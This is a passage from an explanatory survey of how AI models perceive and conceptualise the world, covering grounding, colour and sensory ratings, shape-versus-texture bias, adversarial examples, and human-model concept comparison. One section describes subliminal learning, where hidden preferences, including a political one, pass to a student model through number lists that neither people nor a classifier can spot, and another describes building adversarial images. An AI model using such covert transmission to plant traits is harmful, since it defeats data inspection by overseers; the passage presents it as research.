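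Text can also carry facts about colour that nobody states outright. Many people blind from birth associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. To find out whether language could teach this, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, used word vectors, which a program computes from the company that words keep in a large body of text. They took the direction from "cold" to "hot" and measured how closely the vector for a colour word lined up with it:

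warmth of blue = cos(hot − cold, blue)

Scores like this predicted the associations of both blind and sighted participants. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* reports that studies of brain activity have found colour knowledge derived from language in both groups, but that only people who have seen colours also have a sensory form of it.

### The octopus argument

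In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable until it learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It may manage small talk, but then the other speaker invents a coconut catapult and asks for advice. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus has no idea what a catapult is, even if its reply looks sensible, and that a text-only language model is in the same position.

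*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) questions the intuition. The story does not settle whether the octopus has an internal representation of the catapult that affects its predictions. If it could work out what would happen with a longer arm or a heavier coconut, it would seem to have one. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the argument is strongest on the assumption that an internal state can be about a thing only through a causal or informational link to it. A state might instead represent something through its structure, as a metro map represents a railway because the lines on the map connect in the same way as the tracks. Bender and Koller, however, were asking whether a model understands sentences, not whether it represents the things those sentences describe.

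Another reply is that text reflects what its writers perceive. The islanders' messages have the patterns they do partly because the islanders can see coconuts. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) propose that a society encodes its members' perceptual worlds in language and that a language model decodes the result. They equate each person's Umwelt with the model of the world that person learns by sensing and acting. A language model would then approximate the pooled Umwelten of the people who wrote its training text, and would approximate the world only through them.

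A simple model of communication, the signalling game, shows how much perception a message can carry. A sender observes x and chooses a message m with probability S(m|x), and a receiver tries to reconstruct x from m. The information that the message carries about the observation is

I(X;M) = E[log₂(S(m|x) / S(m))]

where S(m) is the overall probability of the message and E means the average. Suppose there are four equally common shades, and the sender calls two of them "blue" and the other two "green". For each shade, the sender uses the right word with probability 1, while each word has an overall probability of ½. A message therefore carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit, but identifying the exact shade takes 2 bits. A longer description can supply the missing bit if the sender sees the difference and mentions it. Taniguchi and colleagues consider the two-person game too limited to explain a whole language,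 and their own account has many agents who arrive at shared signs together. Their proposal is theoretical, but researchers can test how much perceptual information language models have picked up.

### Testing models on colour, sound and space

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli. For colours, the prompt identified each colour by its hex code, such as #FF0000 for pure red, and included three example pairs with human ratings. Each model rated every pair ten times, and the researchers compared the average ratings with human judgements.

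| Sense | Stimuli | Correlation of the best model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 pure tones | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Speech sounds | 16 recordings of consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

The human data for pitch and consonants were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data. When Marjieh and colleagues split the raters in half, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4's lower score for consonants therefore reflects disagreement among the raters.

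The models also reproduced Western listeners' tendency to hear notes an octave apart as especially alike. A tone with a frequency of f hertz has the pitch number p = 12 log₂(f/440) + 69, so doubling the frequency adds 12 semitones, which is one octave. The models' similarity ratings fell as the notes moved apart in pitch, then rose sharply at exactly 12 semitones.

Pitch, loudness and colour may have scored highest partly because numbers can specify them. A hex code lists the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so the prompt already contains some information about how similar the colours are. The names of flavours and instruments, such as "quinine" and "oboe", contain no such information.

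But the codes can't explain everything, because GPT-4 divided the same colours differently in different languages. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 and Russian speakers name 330 colours. GPT-4's most common answer was *goluboy* for 33 colours and *siniy* for 18, while the Russian speakers' was *goluboy* for 26 and *siniy* for 29. In English, GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its most common answer for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

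Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to recover the coordinates of places and the dates of events from a language model's activations. A linear probe of this kind estimates latitude and longitude each as a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Taniguchi and colleagues cite the result as evidence that language models acquire rich representations of the world. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

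In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours 60 man-made objects were likely to have. Both groups and GPT-4 gave higher numbers for objects that benefit from being colourful, such as fruit candies, than for objects that don't, such as painkillers. The objects came in matched pairs, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. GPT-4's differences within pairs correlated at 0.60 with those of blind people, but at only 0.23 with those of sighted people, which was not statistically significant. When asked to explain its answer about the manual, GPT-4 referred to manuals it had "seen", much as a sighted person might.

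### Where text falls short

Colour and pitch are only a small part of what people know through their bodies. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, rated about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions. For each model and dimension, they tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The last column of the table shows how many of these comparisons gave no credible evidence that the model agreed less.

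| Domain | Example question | Comparisons at the human level |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | How arousing is "flower"? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience "flower" by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do you experience "flower" with movements of the torso? | 2 of 20 |

All six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4. The pattern held when Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete the words were.

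Newer models do better, but only on some tasks. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated 751 nouns on named dimensions such as colour, taste and emotion, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with people, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. In another task, the models responded freely to 293 abstract nouns. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, inner states and emotions, social properties, and word associations, then compared how often each kind appeared for each noun in the models' and people's answers. No model exceeded a correlation of 0.37 with people, against a ceiling of 0.97, and larger models did no better. The models produced more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states.

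The human answers came from a German study while the models worked in English, which may explain some of the gap. But a second experiment with different words gave a similar result, 0.33 against 0.91. The models seem to have much of the relevant information when a question names the sense or emotion, but they use it less than people do when answering freely.

Low ratings can also mislead. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case people's sensory and motor ratings of words. They measured its agreement with people using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which takes the distances between pairs of items in one system and correlates them with the distances between the same pairs in another. On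 English words, agreement rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.577. The model also improved on movement, although the Dutch data covered only the senses. Training on sensory questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less.

This training gave the model no new contact with the world. The model may already have had the information but used the rating scale differently from people, or it may have learned a pattern in how people rate words. Either way, a poor match on ratings does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

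### What adding images changed

GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini also trained on images. Xu and colleagues found that the image-trained models improved most on dimensions closely related to vision. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation with people's visual ratings was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. How closely a dimension was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26% from PaLM to Gemini. Ratings of touch improved too, perhaps because people can often see how something would feel.

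These models differ in much more than images, however, and the companies disclose little about their training. Marjieh and colleagues instead attribute GPT-4's advantage over the older models to richer training on text, because the advantage was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch and taste (0.16 each). More modalities don't always bring a model closer to people. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings were more human-like than those of GPT-4o, a later model that also handles sound. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but before fine-tuning its visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

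The same uncertainty affects the comparison with blind people. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues list GPT-4 among the models trained on images. A firm answer would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

### How images enter a model

A multimodal model usually receives images through a component called an image encoder. In a typical design, software resizes the image to 336 by 336 pixels, for example, and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This produces 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The encoder turns each patch p into a vector

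v = Wp + b + e

where training sets the weights W and b, and e encodes the patch's position in the image. Attention layers combine information from different patches, and a small network converts the results into vectors of the same length as the model's token vectors. These join the text in a single sequence, so the model can relate the word "dog" to the patches that show one. Some models do without a separate encoder and feed the patches more directly into the main network.

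If two photographs differ only in details lost in resizing, the model receives the same input for both. The difference lies outside its Umwelt unless it can crop and enlarge the original. Training can remove further distinctions, because many encoders learn by matching images with their captions, and captions seldom mention details such as how many times two lines cross.

In 2024, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested four leading models on such details in *Vision language models are blind*. The tasks included judging whether two circles overlapped and counting the intersections of two lines. The models averaged less than 60% on these tasks, which people find trivial. Probes trained on the output of image encoders could recover enough information to solve them, so the language models had failed to turn the available information into correct answers. Similarly, the models that miscounted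 letters had the correct count in their activations.

By 2026, multimodal models could caption videos, answer questions about images and match sounds with visible events. The position paper *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (Sminchisescu, 2026) argues that a fluent answer is still weak evidence of perception, because the model may base it on what is usually true of similar scenes. One way to check is to ask the same question without the image. If the model still answers correctly, the question did not test its vision.

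Sminchisescu thinks current systems have strong components but no shared, lasting representation of a scene. Such a representation would keep track of an object while it is hidden and record which of several objects made a sound. Recognising a door is also not enough to determine whether it swings or slides, or whether something is blocking it.

### Watching and acting

Xu and colleagues found that models and people agreed least about movement. They suggest this is because people describe movements less often than sights, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. If the main problem is the shortage of descriptions, video should help, because it shows movements that people don't write about.

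A passive observer can learn a lot about actions from recordings, because they show what happens when others act. A model that watches people lift boxes can learn that heavy ones rise slowly. But to tell whether a closed box is full, the model has to wait for somebody to lift it. A robot can lift the box itself, and if the box does not move, the robot learns that its estimate of the weight was wrong. Sminchisescu calls this active sensing, which means choosing actions partly for the evidence they will provide.

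V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learns from video by predicting its own internal representation of the missing parts instead of their pixels, and its developers used these predictions to plan a robot's movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from the same year, links a model's understanding of images and language to planning and motor control. Systems like these can update their estimate of a situation and change their plans as they act, so they have a functional circle in von Uexküll's sense.

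But correcting an estimate does not change the concepts behind it. A robot that reaches for a cup and misses can revise its estimate of the cup's position and still divide the world into the same kinds of objects. Sminchisescu describes a deeper loop in which the results of actions change a system's lasting memory, its representations and eventually its ontology. He considers this kind of learning important but comparatively underdeveloped.

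## How training data and objectives decide which patterns a model notices

Two systems can respond to different features of the same input. A network trained to recognise dog breeds detects different features in an image from one trained to find tumours, and neither has the better picture of the world. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) give this example in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* and argue that a network's Umwelt depends on its architecture, its training data and its objective, the quantity it is trained to optimise.

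### How training selects patterns

Training usually adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. This procedure doesn't take into account which patterns people can see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this in mathematical form for an image classifier with two labels, say y = +1 for "cat" and y = −1 for "dog". A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the animal looks, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The simplest loss is

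loss = −E[y · (b + Σ w_f f(x))]

where E is the average over images, b is a constant and w_f is the weight of feature f. The slope of this loss with respect to w_f is −E[y · f(x)], so gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to the feature's correlation with the label. A pair of ears and a faint pattern of pixels get the same weight if they predict the label equally well.

Some of these features are fragile. Suppose pointed ears have a correlation of 0.6 with "cat", and an adversary making imperceptible changes to each image can lower it to 0.5. A faint pattern has a correlation of 0.8, but the same adversary can lower it to −0.2. Training without an adversary still favours the faint pattern, because its correlation is higher. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved that standard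 training mainly learns non-robust features in a simplified setting where these are dense and robust features are sparse.

### Texture and shape

People recognise objects mainly by their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested whether image classifiers do the same, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

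The training data may explain this preference for texture. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and small patches of these photographs are often enough to identify the object. A modified network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images, the patch-based network scored only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0%, and its share of shape answers in the test with mixed images rose to 81%. Its architecture and objective had not changed, so the increase in shape answers came from the data.

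Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the label "texture bias" in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the mixed images had texture across the background as well as on the object, which favoured texture answers from networks. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have favoured shape. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture but only 28% when they scrambled local shapes. People kept 76% with local shapes scrambled, and a modern training procedure raised the network's result on that test to 62%. In the same tests on other kinds of images, classifiers for medical images depended most on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

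The shape score can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that people often could not identify the textures in the mixed images. These objections change our picture of what older networks relied on, but Burgert and colleagues' own figures still show a large difference between networks and people.

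That difference depends partly on how a network learns. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast, and gradually became clearer, as human vision does from birth to the age of 25. The shape score rose from 0.34 to as much as 0.90, close to that of adults, and most of the gain came from the gradual increase in contrast. Showing the same stages in random order worked less well. That score comes from the disputed test, but on a different test their network also recognised 36.2% of abstract shapes hidden in scenes, against 8.7% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Size may help too. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that their very large network came closer to people's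 balance of shape and texture than earlier ones.

### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. With images, the alteration can be so small that people see no difference. Researchers had often treated such errors as accidents of high-dimensional mathematics or of limited training data. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alterations contained real information about the categories, and built a dataset to test this:

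1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked a label at random, say "cat".
2. They searched for a small change that made an ordinary trained classifier label the photograph "cat". In symbols, they looked for the image x′ with the lowest loss for the label "cat" among all images within a small distance ε of the original.
3. They stored the altered photograph, which still looked like a dog to a person, with the label "cat".
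4. They repeated this for the whole training set, trained a new classifier on the result, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. Yet a classifier trained on it did much better on normal photographs than chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal photographs from a reduced ImageNet |
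|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels swapped by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule makes the test harder. If every dog is labeled "cat", a dog's visible shape predicts "cat" throughout training, and a classifier that relies on shape will get real dogs wrong. With random labels, the alterations might leak a little visible information about the new label, and a follow-up analysis found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the results in the last row, where visible features point to the wrong answer.

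The result suggests a difference in perception because the patterns worked on unaltered photographs. If the alterations had only exploited a flaw in the first classifier, the second would have learned nothing from them about real dogs and cats. The patterns must therefore occur in ordinary photographs and correlate with the correct categories. This also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered photographs, and those that learned the most were also the easiest to fool with examples made for the original network.

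On this view, the classifier uses evidence that people miss, and it is people who decide that a change they cannot see should not matter. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use these patterns in their own categories if they could recognise them.

Not every adversarial example fits this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such bugs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which non-robust features mislead a classifier on unaltered photographs. It identifies a set of normal test images that networks trained to resist adversaries classify better than standard networks do.

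Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) make a broader objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used several objectives to train networks on images that contained mainly non-robust features. On one dataset, networks that learned from labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy they had with normal images. Networks that learned to restore noisy images kept 14.1%, compared with 86.1% when the images contained robust features instead. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This limits how much such features reveal about objects in general. But the features still predict the labels of new photographs, and their usefulness should depend on the training method if the objective selects the patterns.

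### Probable answers

A language model's main objective is to predict the next token, which rewards it for learning which sequences of words are common. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that this objective would influence models even on tasks with a single correct answer, where it should not matter how common the answer is.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The decoding rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. The probable sentences came from news articles, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones to get "Are dogs yet climbing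 a jungle of their own?", then shuffled the words to make the least probable version. Longer words or extra tokens don't explain the drop, because each replacement had the same number of letters and tokens as the original word. Poor spelling is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a sample of single-token words correctly.

Bayes' rule shows how the effect can arise:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) · P(answer)

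If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second would not matter. If the model is slightly unsure, the coded text might have a likelihood of 0.9 under the correct sentence and 0.1 under a wrong one. When both sentences are equally common, the correct one gets a probability of 0.9. When the wrong one is 100 times as common, the correct one gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 10), or about 0.08. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that the model actually does so.

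How common a task is also matters. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places appears in Internet text over 100 times as often as one that shifts them by 12, because people use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 was also much more reliable at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

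OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a preview version did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Sometimes the effect appeared only in the number of tokens the model used. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task. These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. McCoy and colleagues suggest that running computer code might avoid the problem, because it doesn't involve guessing which text is probable.

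### Traits transmitted through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from text with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything but numbers. A "student", initially a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. Afterwards, it often names the owl as its favourite animal. A control student trains the same way on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

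*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical exchange in which the teacher continues 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. Nothing in such a list suggests owls to a reader.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the effect with 10,000 lists per student, then extended it from animals to politicians. One Qwen student trained on numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and almost absent in the Ministral model. Qwen became less likely to name some target animals, including the elephant and the dog.

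They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, barely above chance (0.5). The student had therefore learned from a difference that this classifier could hardly detect.

The training method also affects which patterns a model picks up. Feng and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats. The copy that could adjust all its weights freely named the cat 3% of the time. When they restricted the other copy's changes to a single direction in each weight matrix, it named the cat 87% of the time. They tentatively suggest that restrictions favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to predict its numbers. Larger amounts of varied data had a similar effect.

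**How a preference can travel.** Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction mostly adds one fixed vector to the teacher's activations. They calculated it as

v = E[h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x)]

where h is the activation and E is the average over prompts x. This vector makes the model favour cats, say, but also slightly changes the probabilities of numbers. Training rewards the student for matching those probabilities, and it does so by learning a similar vector, which brings the preference with it. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of it.

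This account also explains why transfer usually fails between different models. Each model represents "cat" along its own direction, so the same preference changes the numbers differently in each. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, and *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same for a skill. A Nemotron model trained on answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%. Students that shared the teacher's base model improved.

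Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They compared students of small models, most with 160 million parameters, with controls trained on a neutral teacher's numbers.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain in probability of the target animal among those students |
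|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does occur between different models, but it is usually weak. In some of these models, the strongest cases came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text. Part of the signal was simpler than earlier work had suggested. When Tang and colleagues kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers and discarded their order, 40–92% of the effect remained in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another.

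Unrelated networks can learn the same non-robust image features because those features are in the photographs themselves. In subliminal learning, by contrast, the traces in the numbers depend largely on the teacher's weights, so a model with different weights can train on the same list and learn little or nothing about cats. People miss both kinds of pattern, so checking training data by eye is not enough to predict what a model will learn from it. Even without hidden signals, narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in unrelated situations.

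### Shared and English-centred concepts

Many language models are trained mostly on English text. This affects how their tokenizers split other languages, and it might also affect the concepts the models form. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) describes two positions. The first is that a model works in concepts centred on its main training language. Schut and colleagues, for example, found that internal representations align more closely with English even when the input is in another language. The second is that the concepts belong to no particular language. Several teams have supported this view by probing activations or manipulating individual neurons.

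Some of the evidence that models' concepts favour English comes from behaviour. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reviews research which found that models tend to prefer English-like constructions when they write other languages, and that they reason better step by step in English than in the language of the question. But a model with language-neutral concepts could behave the same way if it had more practice writing English. Experiments on activations test the concepts more directly. Copying activations between prompts has shown that a model encodes the language of its answer separately from the content, so researchers can change either without changing the other. Another study in the review found that models develop shared representations in their middle layers largely regardless of the mix of languages in training.

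Translating activations into words can make a model's concepts look more English than they are, because any readout must be in some language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied such a method to an audio model. The recordings and prompts were in English, but only 52.6% of the leading readouts were English words, and 38.5% were Chinese. On a music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. The Chinese word ranked first on 30% of music clips and 6% of other clips, so it was not simply a common token that the method produced everywhere. This pattern fits a shared concept that lies near the words for it in several languages.

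Even when a model shares a concept between languages, the languages it learned can affect how it represents that concept. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared how English concepts were arranged in models trained only on English and in models that had also learned a second language. Some comparisons matched the models on the amount of English, and others on the total amount of training. In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language shifted the positions of English concepts more than changing the random starting weights of an English-only model did. The shift remained after the researchers aligned the models' representations as closely as they could.

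## Comparing a model's concepts with people's

A model's training may give it different concepts from a person's, but nobody can read either set directly, because neither brain scans nor a network's activations come with labels. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared concepts, since two people who both call a penguin a bird may still disagree about whether it is more like a chicken or a whale. Researchers therefore give people and models the same items and compare which items each treats as similar.

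### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distances between the same items in two systems and correlates the two sets of distances. *Representational geometry* explains why this is easier than comparing activity directly, which requires matching a brain's neurons with a network's units. RSA avoids that difficult step because the distance between "dog" and "wolf" is a single number in both systems.

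Suppose a person rates how different four things are from one another on a scale from 0 to 10. A model represents each thing with two numbers: dog (2, 5), wolf (2, 0), cat (2, 6) and car (0, 5). The first number separates the animals from the car, and the second roughly tracks how often the thing is found around people's homes. The model's distance between two things is the straight-line distance between their points. For cat and car, it is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2.

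| Pair | Person's rating (rank) | Model's distance (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 2 (1) | 5.0 (4) | 9 |
| dog–cat | 3 (2) | 1.0 (1) | 1 |
| wolf–cat | 4 (3) | 6.0 (6) | 9 |
| dog–car | 8 (4) | 2.0 (2) | 4 |
| cat–car | 9 (5) | 2.2 (3) | 4 |
| wolf–car | 10 (6) | 5.4 (5) | 1 |

Ranks are safer to compare than the raw numbers, because nobody knows what distance a rating of 8 stands for. Spearman's rank correlation is

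ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference in rank for each pair and n is the number of pairs. Here Σd² is 28 and n is 6, so ρ = 1 − 168/210 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that both systems put the pairs in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.

The model scores low because it groups the car with the pets and leaves the wolf on its own. Its first number does distinguish animals from cars, though. If that number were five times as large, 10 instead of 2 for each animal, the three pairs that include the car would become the most distant and ρ would rise to 0.94. A model that makes the same distinction as people can therefore still score low because it gives the distinction less weight.

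### The odd-one-out task

RSA measures how much two systems disagree, but not what they disagree about. To find that out, researchers infer which properties each system uses to judge things. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides the context for comparing any pair. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when the third object is wine.

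A program then gives every object a list of weights, one for each dimension and none of them negative. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that a participant pairs objects i and j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

P(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

Say there are two dimensions, "food" and "drink". The tomato has the weights (1, 0), milk and wine both have (1, 1), and the table has (0, 0). With the table as the third object, the tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so the probability of pairing the tomato with milk is about 0.58. With wine as the third object, milk and wine have a similarity of 2, and that probability falls to 0.21.

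The program finds the dimensions by starting with random weights and adjusting them until the probabilities fit the recorded choices, while a penalty pushes most weights towards zero. People then name each dimension after looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

The largest human dataset of this kind uses 1,854 everyday objects. About 12,340 people judged 4.7 million triplets of these objects, or 0.44% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* uses 66 dimensions inferred from these choices to estimate how similar any two objects are, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the dimensions' labels, which include "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "red" and "tubular".

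### Language models and everyday objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the same 4.7 million triplets. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, as the human participants had. The researchers inferred 66 dimensions from each model's choices and compared them with the human ones. They also tested how well the dimensions sorted 1,112 of the objects into 18 categories, such as animals and vehicles.

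| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Objects sorted into the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object to explain most choices | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

Some of the unmatched dimensions are small cases of ontology mismatch. Gemini split the human dimension "fluid-related" into one for containers and one for fluids, and merged "animal-related" and "disgusting" into "insect-related". GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock, but none for colours such as red. On some triplets, people paired two objects because both were red, while GPT-3.5 relied on a property such as "protective".

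Some of this difference may arise because the descriptions defined the objects and seldom mentioned what a particular photograph showed. Du and colleagues found that describing each image brought the choices closer to people's. The threshold of 0.4 is also lenient, since two dimensions with that correlation share only 16% of their variance. Both models date from 2023, but *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method. Its representations, derived from language models, predicted people's odd-one-out choices fairly well but diverged from them on visual dimensions.

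The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity in the model. For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues compared the similarities implied by a model's choices with the distances between its activations. The two correlated at 0.55 in Llama 3.1 and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images. Qwen2-VL's choices correlated with people's at 0.70, but its activation distances at only 0.42. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's similarities stayed much the same whether they listed features, rated pairs or chose which of two items was more like a third. The similarities from GPT-3-era models changed with the task. One task may therefore be a poor guide to the concepts a model uses in another.

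### Vision networks

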